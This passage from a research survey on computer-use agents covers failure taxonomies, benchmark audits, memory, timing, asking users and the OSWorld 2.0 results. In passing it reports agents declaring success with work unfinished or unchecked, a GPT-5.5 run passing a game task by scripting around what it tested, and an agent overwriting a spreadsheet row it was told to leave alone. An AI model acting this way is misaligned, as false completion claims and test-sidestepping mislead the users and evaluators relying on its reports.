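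Zheng and colleagues didn't test the opposite case, perfect decisions with automatic grounding, but a rough estimate is possible. If grounding succeeds or fails independently of everything else, the chance that it is good enough for a whole task is 0.378 / 0.511, or about 74%. Perfect decisions would then have raised success from 37.8% to about 74%, a gain of 36 points, compared with 13 from perfect grounding. Independence is a crude assumption, because a confusing page probably makes both parts harder, and "everything else" includes reading the page and knowing when to stop as well as planning. Still, the estimate suggests that grounding was not SeeAct's largest problem on live sites, even in early 2024.

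The oracle test also slightly overstates how much of the failure is due to grounding. A person can often work out what a vague description refers to, so some of the gain may come from making up for poor descriptions. But the test also understates how hard grounding can be, because SeeAct's automatic method chose among elements listed in the page's code, which is easier than giving coordinates on a screenshot.

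### From clicks to plans

Agents that had to give click coordinates often missed in 2024. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts on OSWorld and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The comments in the agents' code often described a detailed and correct plan that the clicks failed to carry out. Some agents used up their steps clicking and adjusting after a miss, while others opened an unrelated program or pop-up by mistake and couldn't get back.

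Weak knowledge of software was the other main problem. When the task was to reduce an image's brightness in GIMP, a photo editor, the agent didn't know which menu to open and tried things at random until it ran out of steps.

The 75% figure counts failures that contained a bad click, but some of those attempts might have failed anyway. OSWorld's results suggest that many would have. GPT-4 failed almost nine in ten of its tasks even with the accessibility tree, and a model that reads the tree hardly needs to locate anything in an image. The tree is far from an oracle, but it removes much of the pointing problem.

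A year later, Agashe and colleagues sorted the failures of Agent S2, which uses specialist grounding models to place its clicks, into five types. Planning failures, in which the manager's list of subgoals was inadequate, were the most frequent. Grounding failures were less common than in earlier studies. In the other three types, the agent failed to operate an element, to find one, or to recognise that a task was impossible.

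Agent S2's specialists probably explain part of this change. When Agashe and colleagues removed the textual expert and reran the tasks that had used it, the share of subtasks completed fell from 70.6% to 65.2%. Removing the structural expert, which writes to spreadsheet cells, lowered the share from 73.7% to 69.4%. With one source of failure reduced, the others make up a larger share of the failures that remain.

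In *MMBench-GUI*, published a few months after Agent S2, Wang and colleagues still called grounding the primary bottleneck. They found that adding a dedicated grounder raised success sharply, and that success grew almost in proportion to grounding accuracy. This is compatible with the Agent S2 finding, because they were adding a grounder to agents that lacked a good one, while Agent S2 already had several.

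Which part fails also depends on how hard the task is. *OS-MAP* (2025) reports a different bottleneck at each of its four levels. Agents had trouble with execution on the simplest tasks, with planning at the second level, and with adapting to surprises at the third. On the hardest tasks they had trouble coordinating several programs. For example, they filled in a form before reading the email that contained the details.

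### An audit of 150 recorded failures

All these analyses assume that an attempt marked as a failure really failed. Dong, Ma and colleagues tested this assumption in July 2026 in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, the audit mentioned in the section on grounding. They took 150 attempts marked as failures on five benchmarks from data that other researchers had released. OSWorld, WebArena and VisualWebArena, which adds tasks that depend on images, supplied 103 of them. The others came from WorkArena, a set of office tasks in the business software ServiceNow, and AssistantBench, which consists of questions about the open web.

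Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, separately read every attempt, including its screenshots. They first decided whether the agent had really failed. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 attempts without seeing the models' answers. These included all 74 on which the models disagreed about whether the agent had failed or why. A majority vote settled the remaining disagreements.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Genuine failures | Evaluator errors | Broken tasks | Unclear |
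|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%). Evaluator errors caused 16 of these (10.7% of all verdicts) and broken tasks caused 7 (4.7%). In one evaluator error, a WebArena agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the checking script rejected the answer. One broken OSWorld task was to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. AssistantBench's broken tasks included searches that ended at a CAPTCHA.

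The 15.3% is a share of failures, so it doesn't mean that scores are 15 points too low. If an agent scores 40%, evaluator errors at the audited rate would hide about 6 points of real success (10.7% of the 60% marked as failures). Scripts can also pass attempts that should fail, and the audit didn't cover any passes. Broken tasks probably make up a larger share of a strong agent's failures, because a strong agent fails fewer of the other tasks.

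The reviewers then assigned one cause to each of the 122 genuine failures, using a scheme adapted from research on teams of agents. The rule was to pick the earliest failure that made the attempt unsuccessful, even if a later symptom was more obvious.

| Group | Cause | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and specification: 43 (35.2%) | Repeating a plan without finding an alternative | 20 |
| | Violating the user's instructions | 18 |
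| | Relying on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 |
| Execution and grounding: 17 (13.9%) | Choosing the wrong place or control | 9 |
| | Using a tool with invalid arguments, or reaching its limits | 6 |
| | Losing information from earlier steps | 2 |
| Verification and feedback: 48 (39.3%) | Repeating an action that has no effect | 36 |
| | Stopping too early | 8 |
| | Missing a check or checking wrongly | 4 |
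| Other: 14 (11.5%) | Ambiguous between groups | 8 |
| | Outside all three groups | 6 |

The most common cause of failure by far was repeating an action that did nothing. In one WorkArena attempt, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". An engineer could blame perception, reasoning or planning for this, as with the locked sheet in the first section, so the largest category of failure doesn't belong to any one of the three.

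The two models reviewing the attempts agreed much more on whether an attempt had failed than on why. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.71 for failure and 0.41 for cause. Verification led planning by only 48 to 43, and that lead could easily disappear with other reviewers. Execution's third place is more secure, because it would stay third even if all eight ambiguous cases were assigned to it.

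Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude changed 13, and both missed many of the evaluator errors they had found before. A diagnosis based only on the agent's written reasoning and actions would therefore be considerably less reliable.

### How memory changed the mix of failures

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, changed the agent and watched what happened to each kind of failure. They ran GPT-5.4-mini on 316 OSWorld tasks with up to 50 steps each, and had a model label the failed attempts with four categories:

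- Cognitive failure, which is mostly planning and reasoning, such as choosing the wrong next step or stopping too early.
- Visual misunderstanding, such as believing that a menu is open when it isn't.
- Hidden-operation blindness, when the right command is out of sight in a menu or requires a keyboard shortcut, and the agent doesn't find it.
- Grounding error, when the agent intends the right target but misses it.

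They then gave the agent a memory of demonstrations by showing it screenshots from similar past work. One version used whole screenshots and another used crops of the region each action had affected. Their full system, AGMem, also limited the search to examples relevant to the current subtask. When it detected a mistake by the agent, it supplied examples of recovering from similar mistakes.

| Memory | Success | Cognitive | Visual | Hidden operation | Grounding |
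|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Whole screenshots | 20.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| Crops | 25.8% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| AGMem | 27.2% | 67.1% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

The failure columns give each label's share of all tasks, and one task can have several labels. Without memory, the agent completed 18.3% of the tasks, so the cognitive label applied to nearly every failure and is therefore little help in deciding what to fix.

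Whole screenshots reduced cognitive and visual failures but increased the other two kinds. Choi and colleagues think the extra images filled the model's context with irrelevant detail, which made hidden commands and exact positions harder to find. Or the agent may have got further and so met new problems.

One of their examples fits that second explanation. The task was to add a "dissolve" transition to a slide, using a panel opened from an icon on the right of the window. Without memory, the agent clicked on the wrong menu. With whole screenshots, it chose the correct icon but missed it. With a crop, it hit the icon. The second attempt came closer to succeeding than the first, but it added a grounding error that could not have occurred earlier, because the agent had not yet chosen the correct icon.

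The mix of errors also varied with the software. On WebForge, a set of web tasks, the same model without memory made grounding errors in 70.0% of tasks and missed hidden operations in only 8.0%. Choi and colleagues point out that controls on websites are usually visible, but many small ones are often packed together.

### A benchmark where execution stayed the largest problem

The shift in errors from clicking to planning isn't universal. In *NaturalGAIA*, Zheng, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that operational errors, which they define as correct perception followed by imprecise action, were the largest category in every system they tested, with rates from 19% to 30%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rate was 2.9% for planning and reasoning, 11.4% for missing knowledge of an app, and higher still for operational errors.

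Their 276 tasks are chains of searches across everyday apps, mostly run on an Android phone. One asks for an album by a singer whom the user identifies only through a duet with someone born in West Reading. The agents had more trouble operating the apps than doing the reasoning that such a task seems to test. The researchers blame crowded screens and slow models. By the time a model has chosen an action, a pop-up may have covered the target.

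They also replaced parts of an agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, an existing phone agent scored 21.1% on a measure that gives harder tasks more weight. Adding a separate planner raised this to 28.3%, and replacing the part that operates the phone raised it to 38.3%. The new part, Jarvis, selects elements by their identifiers in the accessibility tree, so it doesn't have to estimate coordinates. Perceptual errors fell from 7.1% to 3.3%, but operational errors fell only from 25.6% to 20.0%. Most operational errors evidently had some cause other than bad coordinates, so a better grounder would not have removed them.

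Adding the planner produced a gain of 7 points, and adding Jarvis after it produced another 10. Jarvis may have helped more because the planner was already giving it better instructions. The researchers didn't report results for Jarvis without the planner, so we can't tell which part mattered more.

### When most failures are planning failures

A count like Agent S2's does not show that planning is the bottleneck, in the sense that better planning would raise success more than any other improvement. Suppose, for example, that an agent attempts 100 tasks. Its plan is right in 60 of them and its execution is right in 50, independently of the plan.

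| | Execution right | Execution wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan right | 30 (successes) | 30 |
| Plan wrong | 20 | 20 |

The agent fails 70 tasks. Only the plan is wrong in 20 of them, only the execution is wrong in 30, and both are wrong in 20. Perfect planning alone would therefore fix 20 tasks, and perfect execution alone would fix 30. But a reviewer who labels each failure by its earliest mistake, with the plan coming first, would count 40 planning failures and 30 execution failures. A reviewer who labels every visible misclick as an execution error would count 20 planning failures and 50 execution failures from the same attempts.

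The simplest version of this problem is unlikely to overturn the audit's result, because the audit labelled 43 failures as planning and 17 as execution. Perfect planning would rescue fewer than 17 tasks only if more than 26 of the 43 planning failures also contained another fatal mistake. The 36 attempts with repeated, useless actions are harder to interpret. If an agent clicks just beside a button and then repeats the click ten times, it could have succeeded either by hitting the button the first time or by noticing that nothing had changed. Xie and colleagues would have recorded an inaccurate click. The audit's rules would allow a reviewer to record a failure of feedback, because the first miss was recoverable. Part of the apparent shift since 2024 may therefore come from different labelling rules, although grounding has certainly improved as well.

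Other studies categorize failures differently. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) divided 80 failures at the visible interface into problems carrying out a workflow (61.3%) and problems finding controls (38.7%). It counted self-checking failures under whichever problem they accompanied, so self-checking could not appear as a main cause. *ElderBench* attributed 57.1% of one phone agent's 63 failures to misunderstanding what the user wanted or what the agent could do, and only 3.2% to visual and action errors. The audit would probably count many of those misunderstandings as planning failures. In *GUITAR* (2026), "instruction grounding" means turning a complicated request into steps, not finding a button.

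Planning and execution errors can also cause one another. *Plover* (2026) traced four of its cases of execution drift, a third of the total, to a planning error. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes the reverse. After earlier mistakes, an agent installing an extension in a code editor looked for the install command in the wrong menu and eventually abandoned its original plan. Someone who saw only the end of that attempt might blame the planning.

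Even a large drop in one category of error may barely raise the success rate. In Choi and colleagues' agent, visual misunderstandings fell from 68.3% of tasks in the version that used crops to 32.3% in the full AGMem system, but success rose by only 1.4 percentage points, or about four tasks. Most of the tasks in which the agent no longer misread the screen must have failed for some other reason.

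Labels are still useful for deciding what to test next. The audit suggests that a simple program could flag repeated actions on an unchanged screen without calling a model, though the flags haven't been checked against human labels and a slow-loading page could cause false alarms. A harness could then restore the computer to the first repetition, tell the agent that its last action changed nothing, and let it continue. Comparing these runs with runs without the message would measure how many tasks failed because the agent lacked that feedback.

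## Long tasks in changing environments: abilities the three-part division leaves out

Most of the tasks described so far take a person a few minutes, and nothing on the computer changes unless the agent changes it. Office work can take a whole afternoon, a colleague may change the instructions halfway through, and sometimes the agent has to ask someone for a missing figure. Agents that do well on short tasks often fail at this kind of work, for reasons that are hard to classify as perception, reasoning or planning. They lose track of what they read earlier, click on things that have since moved, submit work without checking it, and guess when they should ask.

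### Inside OSWorld 2.0

The fullest evidence comes from *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark released in June 2026 by XLANG Lab, which also made the original OSWorld. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls (requests to act or to look at something) per task, compared with about 30 on the original benchmark. The tasks include visa applications, purchase orders, video editing and rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. Nearly two-thirds need at least two programs or online services.

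The researchers built 31 websites to stand in for services such as Gmail, Slack and online banking. They can reset these sites before every attempt and read the stored results afterwards. In ten of the tasks, new emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it should do. The agent can also question a simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answers only from facts the task's designers supplied. Six tasks require the agent to realise that it should ask the user.

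Each task has about 27 checks on average, and some count for more than others. Scripts carry out most of them, while judgements by a language model make up 11.5% of the total score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists two results for each agent. One is binary completion, the share of tasks in which every check passes. The other is the partial score, the average share of a task's checks that pass. For N tasks, they are

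binary completion = (1/N) Σᵢ bᵢ

partial score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ

Here cᵢⱼ is 1 if check j of task i passes and 0 otherwise, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of that check, with the weights in each task adding up to 1. The value bᵢ is 1 only if every check in task i passes. An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checks in every task would have a partial score of 96.3% and a binary completion of zero. The two scores measure different things, so one agent's partial score can't be compared with another agent's binary completion.

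### A reimbursement claim in 493 steps

In one task, the user has attended NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to claim back the costs. The task begins with the reimbursement rules open in a word processor and the user's email, bank account and expense system open in browser tabs. The user asks the agent to follow the rules, check the charges against the bank account, and take personal details from an earlier claim. *OSWorld 2.0* describes one attempt in detail.

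| Step | Where | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Reimbursement rules | Read the account code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare |
| 97 | Email | Opened a receipt for three nights in San Diego, $1,230.62 |
| 102 | Email | Opened a receipt for four nights in Menlo Park, $2,353.99 |
| 139 | Expense system | Opened an old claim to find the employee number and cost centre |
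| 249 | Bank | Listed the charges for two flights and two stays |
| 274 | Command line | Ran a script that built three documents of evidence |
| 290 | Expense system | Filled in the first page of a new claim |
| 492 | Expense system | Submitted the claim |

None of these steps is especially hard by itself. The agent has to pick the right figure from a Menlo Park receipt that lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total, but it can read that figure directly. The difficulty comes from the distance between related steps. The agent began the new claim 281 steps after reading the account codes and 151 steps after looking up the employee number. An email may also change the claim while the agent is working, and the agent needs to ask the user about one inconsistency in the evidence.

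The agent submitted a claim with five expense lines and three attachments, and scored 0.76. It had entered a wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. The attempt counts as a failure under binary completion, and a finance office could well send such a claim back.

### The first results

The table shows the first results, from runs of up to 500 steps per task. "Batched" means the model could request several actions at once.

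| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $4 |

GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks, so getting far into a task is a different skill from finishing it. GPT-5.5 completed about the same share of tasks with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. A model labelled the behaviour in each attempt, and people then checked the labels. By these labels, GPT-5.5 ran short of steps or time in only one of the 108 tasks. In 90 of them, it stopped or declared success with important work unfinished or insufficiently checked.

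Longer tasks were harder for all four models in the breakdown below, which leaves out Claude Opus 4.8. The figures are binary completion.

| Time for a skilled person | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
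| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The zeros in the last row come from only 17 tasks. A model that could complete 10% of such tasks would still fail all 17 about one time in six, so the decline over the whole table is better evidence than the last row alone.

The researchers also divided the attempts into five-step windows and recorded what the agent was doing in each. Finding things on the screen took 15.5% of the effort, working out what the tools do took 13.8%, and checking took 9.8%. Recovering from mistakes and repairing them took less than 7% combined for every model. An agent that made no mistakes would have nothing to repair, but these agents failed most of their tasks, so they probably overlooked many errors or left them uncorrected.

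The models had different working styles. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code and files in 77 of the 108 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 combined code with the visible interface in 51 and relied mostly on the interface in 29. MiniMax M3 spent 46 tasks mainly searching, retrying and changing approach. *OSWorld 2.0* suggests that wavering between styles is itself a cause of failure. But there was only one run per model, and a weak model may waver because nothing it tries is working.

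### Scores since June

Scores have risen quickly, but many come from different versions of the test. XLANG Lab released a new version in August that changed some tasks and their grading. OpenAI reports scores on a subset of that version that runs without internet access. Anthropic changed the tasks and the grading for its test of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results and notes how developers obtained them. Vellum, an AI software company, quotes Anthropic's figures for two older models from the same comparison.

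| Version of the test | Model | Partial score | Binary completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June release, official settings | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Runs by Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark (release not stated) | Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| August release, Meta's harness | Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| August release, offline subset | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not reported |
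| | Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | Not reported |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | Not reported |
| Anthropic's modified tasks and grading | Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 72.9% | 36.1% |

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were run on different tests, so Fable 5.1's 77.9% doesn't show that it is better than Astra. Claude Opus 5 was run on both, which allows a rough comparison. Astra scored 2.4 points higher than Opus 5 on the offline subset, and Fable 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher on the modified tasks. By that measure the two leaders are about level. Opus 5's own partial score ranges from 68.3% to 75.4% depending on the setup, a spread as large as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

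Models have still improved since June. Steel.dev records that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it reported a partial score of 70.6% for the model and 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 in the same table. The site has no entry for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current score may be higher than any it lists. But the longest tasks are not solved. Even on Anthropic's modified version, Fable 5.1 left something wrong or unfinished in 58% of tasks.

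The failures below come from models tested in June. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the examples still show which abilities long tasks require.

### Memory for the state of the task

Memory for task state means keeping facts, decisions and open questions available over many steps, and replacing them when they go out of date. The agent had to remember one figure in the budget task, but the reimbursement task required it to remember account codes, amounts, dates, personal details and a list of documents to attach.

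Suppose an agent reads the airfare code correctly at step 9, understands what it is for and plans to enter it later. By step 290, the code has dropped out of the model's context (the text and images it can take in at once), and the agent enters a wrong one. If the agent fills in the form correctly when someone supplies the code at step 290, its perception, reasoning and planning were good enough, and its memory failed. UI-TARS kept at most five recent screenshots, so it would have lost the one showing the rules long before step 290. It would still have had the code only if it had written it down in its thoughts.

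Memory depends on the other abilities. Deciding what to write down is partly planning, because the agent has to predict what it will need later. Working out which of two conflicting records is current takes reasoning. But an agent can plan and reason well and still lose information it wrote down earlier.

A purchase-order task combines these abilities. An accountant wants the agent to fill in an order form using rules a manager posted in a team chat. While the agent is working, the manager makes an exception for a camera, then raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to notice each message, drop the old rule, and find and correct the rows that relied on it. Revising a plan is part of planning, but here the agent also needs a record of which decisions depended on which rule.

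GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a late approval for one purchase. MiniMax M3 found some of the corrections but changed the protected row and missed the approval.

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that failures cluster where agents have to recover or maintain information that the instructions don't give them. The researchers read three models' attempts and recorded, for each kind of difficulty in a task, whether the agent dealt with it, failed because of it, or never really faced it. This is more informative than a raw score, because an agent may fail a memory task for a reason unrelated to memory.

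The raw scores don't show the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.5% on the 43 tasks that involve tracking many items and 43.9% on the 45 that need visual precision. This gap counts against the paper's claim that these failures have little to do with basic control of the interface, though it doesn't show that memory is the easier ability, because the two sets of tasks overlap and differ in other ways. The behaviour labels also count against the claim, since they record trouble reading or using the screen in 46% of Claude Opus 4.7's attempts and 20% of GPT-5.5's.

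A harness can supply some of the memory a model lacks. OpenAI says the summaries models usually rely on in long sessions can lose details such as why a fix failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes and search its earlier context, including details it didn't write down. Memory therefore depends on the whole system, and changing the harness could improve it without changing the model.

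### Acting in time

Another task asks the agent to select a suite at a Paris hotel on a copy of a travel website. A promotional pop-up drifts across the page, and the agent has to close it before choosing the hotel. In the recorded attempt, the agent correctly located the close button in its screenshot and clicked there, but the pop-up had already moved. The agent tried again and missed again. It noted that the pop-up kept reappearing, but the pop-up had never closed.

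For a pop-up moving at a steady speed, a click aimed at the button's old position will hit only if

v × τ ≤ r

where v is the speed of the pop-up, τ is the time between the screenshot and the click, and r is the distance from the point the agent chose to the edge of the button behind it. If the pop-up moves at 20 pixels per second and r is 12 pixels, the click has to arrive within 0.6 seconds. A model that takes five seconds will click 100 pixels behind its target, however accurate its grounding.

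Chen and Wang divide this process into four events: the screen changes, the agent receives an observation, the agent commits to an action, and the application receives that action. The order of these events determines what kind of failure occurs and what would prevent it.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | A notification disappears before the agent observes it | Keep observing while the model computes |
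| Stale | A newer image shows the pop-up's new position, but the agent uses the old one | Let new observations change a decision in progress |
| Invalidated | The pop-up moves after the agent commits to a click and before the click arrives | Deliver the action faster |
| Late | The click arrives after the offer has closed | Shorten the whole response |

Agents attempted five small tasks under three conditions. In Paused, the task waits while the agent computes. In Replay, the agent sees the screen changing, but a correct response remains valid until the agent acts. In Live, the task continues while the agent computes, so a correct response can become invalid before the agent acts. An agent with a separate planner and grounder succeeded 96% of the time in Replay and 29% in Live. The images changed on the same schedule in both conditions, so the changing images alone can't explain the drop.

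Their most revealing experiment used the drifting balloon from the first section. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, chose to click on the balloon. Just before the click went out, the software around the model replaced the original position with the latest one it had observed. At the higher speeds, this raised success from 0% to 100%, with 100 trials for each result. The model took just as long to respond with the change as without it. In the formula, τ fell from the model's full thinking time to the short gap since the last observation.

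The same model went from always failing to always succeeding, so its ability to recognise the balloon and decide what to do can't have been the problem. This kind of timing depends on the loop that connects the model to the screen. It becomes part of planning when the agent can choose how to handle the delay, for example by waiting for the pop-up to stop or by thinking less before a quick click. Sometimes the agent also has to change its decision, not just update a position. In another of Chen and Wang's tasks, a trading signal reverses and the correct action changes with it.

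These experiments show how timing failures arise, but not how often they occur in ordinary work. Only six of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* have a screen that keeps changing between observation and action, and even the scores on those six are weak evidence of how well a model handles timing. GPT-5.5 completed three of them, but in one, a copy of Chrome's dinosaur game, it inserted a script that read the game's pixels and played automatically. Because the script did the reacting, the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 could respond in time by looking and clicking.

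### Checking one's own work

One user in *OSWorld 2.0* is afraid of spiders and wants the agent to black them out in a 19-second clip from a video game. The agent looked at sample frames and wrote a script that drew 14 black boxes at set times. It then confirmed that the new video had the right length and number of frames, which a program could report, but did not make sure of what mattered most to the user, that the boxes covered the spiders. About 8.5 seconds in, the black box was on the right of the picture and the spider was on the left. The attempt scored 0.69.

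As with the locked budget sheet, checking draws on perception, reasoning and planning, but an agent can have all three and still not check. If the model can tell that the box misses the spider when someone shows it the frame at 8.5 seconds, it could have caught the error but didn't check. If it can't, more checking of the same kind would not have helped.

An engineering task comes closer to that second possibility. The agent had to use a design program to rebuild a metal bracket from a drawing. It compared its model with a reference picture, rewrote its script twice and inspected the result again, but its checks weren't precise enough to find that the main cylinder still had the wrong diameter. It scored 0.35 after 202 steps.

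An agent also needs to know what to check for, which the request may not specify. In another task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 uploaded a healthcare project to GitLab, a site for sharing code, and earned full marks. But a separate safety check found that one of the uploaded files contained a secret access key, which the researchers had planted. The agent had seen the key earlier and treated it as part of the running program rather than something to remove.

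### Knowing when to ask

Sometimes an agent can't find what it needs, however long it looks. One task is to apply for a DS-2019, a form that visitors need for a US exchange visa. The applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. In one attempt, the agent completed all nine questionnaires, stopped before the final signature and told the user about the shortfall. The user supplied a new certificate. The agent noticed that the file came from a hidden folder and had the same account number and dates as the old one, so it raised the problem again before continuing. Weaker agents submitted the application without the missing evidence.

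A simple rule captures much of the decision. The agent should ask if

p × C > c

where p is the probability that its best guess is wrong, C is the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and c is the cost of interrupting the user. Suppose a question costs the user two minutes. If there is a 10% chance that a guess would lead to ten hours of extra work, the expected loss is 60 minutes and the agent should ask. If a wrong guess about a file name would take one minute to fix, it should go ahead.

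Applying this rule is reasoning, but the agent needs numbers that no screenshot shows. To estimate p, it has to know how reliable its own conclusions are. C and c depend on what the user cares about and how much the user minds being interrupted. Some decisions, such as whether to sign a legal statement, also belong to the user even when the agent is fairly sure of the answer. To know when to ask, the agent therefore has to reason about its own knowledge and authority as well as the state of the computer.

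There is still little evidence about this ability. On the six tasks that involve asking, Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%, and each completed one task. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, the model can continue with other work while it waits for a reply. OpenAI supports this description with examples, not a benchmark score.

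### Why human time predicts agent success less well

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a time horizon, which is how long a software task can take a person before a model's success rate falls to half. This measure is useful because success on METR's software tasks depends mainly on how long they take a person. Time matters in computer use too, since GPT-5.5's completion rate fell from 24.0% to zero as tasks took people longer. But *OSWorld 2.0* found that human time was less closely related to difficulty for agents.

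The researchers called a task easy for people if it took less than half an hour and hard if it took more than two hours. They called it easy for agents if five models had an average partial score above 0.7, and hard if the average was below 0.3. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents. But of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11.1% were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard for agents.

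The 11.1% is weaker evidence than it looks. The published percentages fit a total of only nine short tasks, so 11.1% is one task. The threshold for "easy" was also hard to reach, because two of the five models had partial scores that averaged about 22% over the whole benchmark. If those two had scored 22% on a task and the three stronger models had scored 100%, the average would have been 69%, just below the threshold. The human times are also rough, because they come from ranges such as "10 to 30 minutes" that two annotators gave for each task.

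Completion rates on short tasks are stronger evidence that length is not the main obstacle. On tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 had the highest completion rate of the four models, at only 24%.

Measuring a task by how long it takes a person leaves out difficulties that people overcome almost without noticing. Closing a moving pop-up takes a person about a second, so it adds almost nothing to the task's estimated length, but it can stop an agent that works from separate screenshots. A person watching an edited video sees at once that a spider is still visible, while an agent may have to extract the right frame first. Software tasks contain fewer of these difficulties, because code doesn't change while the model thinks and the model can often run tests to check its work. A model's time horizon on software is therefore an unreliable guide to how long it can work on a computer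 when the screen keeps changing or the result has to look right.

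## Operating the interface or going round it with code

GPT-5.5 passed the dinosaur-game task in *OSWorld 2.0* with a script that played the game, and it mainly used code on most of the benchmark's tasks. A live test that checks only the computer's final state scores a task the same whether the agent ran one script or clicked a hundred times. A high score could therefore come from skill with windows and menus, skill at programming, or good judgement about which to use.

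### One spreadsheet task, done both ways

One OSWorld task asks the agent to fill every blank cell between B1 and E30 of an open LibreOffice Calc spreadsheet with the value above it. The range has 120 cells. Suppose the blanks form 20 separate gaps.

An agent working through the interface can fill a gap by dragging from the filled cell above it to the bottom of the gap, then pressing Ctrl+D, which copies the top cell down. That takes two actions per gap, or 40 for all 20 gaps, plus scrolling and saving. An agent that gets 99% of its drags right and never checks them would fill every gap correctly about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82).

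An agent with a command line can use openpyxl, a Python package for editing spreadsheets:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

book = load_workbook("sales.xlsx")
sheet = book.active
for row in range(2, 31):
    for column in range(2, 6):
        cell = sheet.cell(row, column)
        if cell.value is None:
            cell.value = sheet.cell(row - 1, column).value
book.save("sales.xlsx")
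```

The program goes down the sheet row by row and copies a value into each blank cell. Running it takes one action regardless of the number of blank cells, and a sheet of 30,000 rows would only require changing the number in the fifth line.

| | Through the interface | With a script |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | Decide whether a cell containing only a space counts as blank | The same |
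| Finding the data | Read the sheet and scroll through it | Find out which file is open and which sheet to edit |
| Making the change | 20 drags and 20 key presses | One program |
| Likely mistake | A drag stops one row short | A wrong rule fills every gap wrongly |
| Checking | Look over the whole range | Count the remaining blanks, then look at the window |

The script edits the file on disk, while Calc still shows the copy it loaded. Any unsaved changes in that window are missing from the file, and saving from the window later can overwrite the script's work. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks that need both clicking and code, describes a similar accident. GPT-5.4 edited a document's underlying file correctly, but LibreOffice Writer still showed the old text. The agent concluded that its edit had failed, repeated the procedure and replaced the correct file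 with an out-of-date one.

Using the interface can also cause errors. If the cell above a gap contains a formula, Ctrl+D copies the formula and adjusts its references, so the new cell may show a different value from the one the user wanted.

Only clicking through the interface depends heavily on GUI grounding. An agent that succeeds with the script has understood the request and can program, but may still be unable to operate Calc.

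### How much of OSWorld needs the interface

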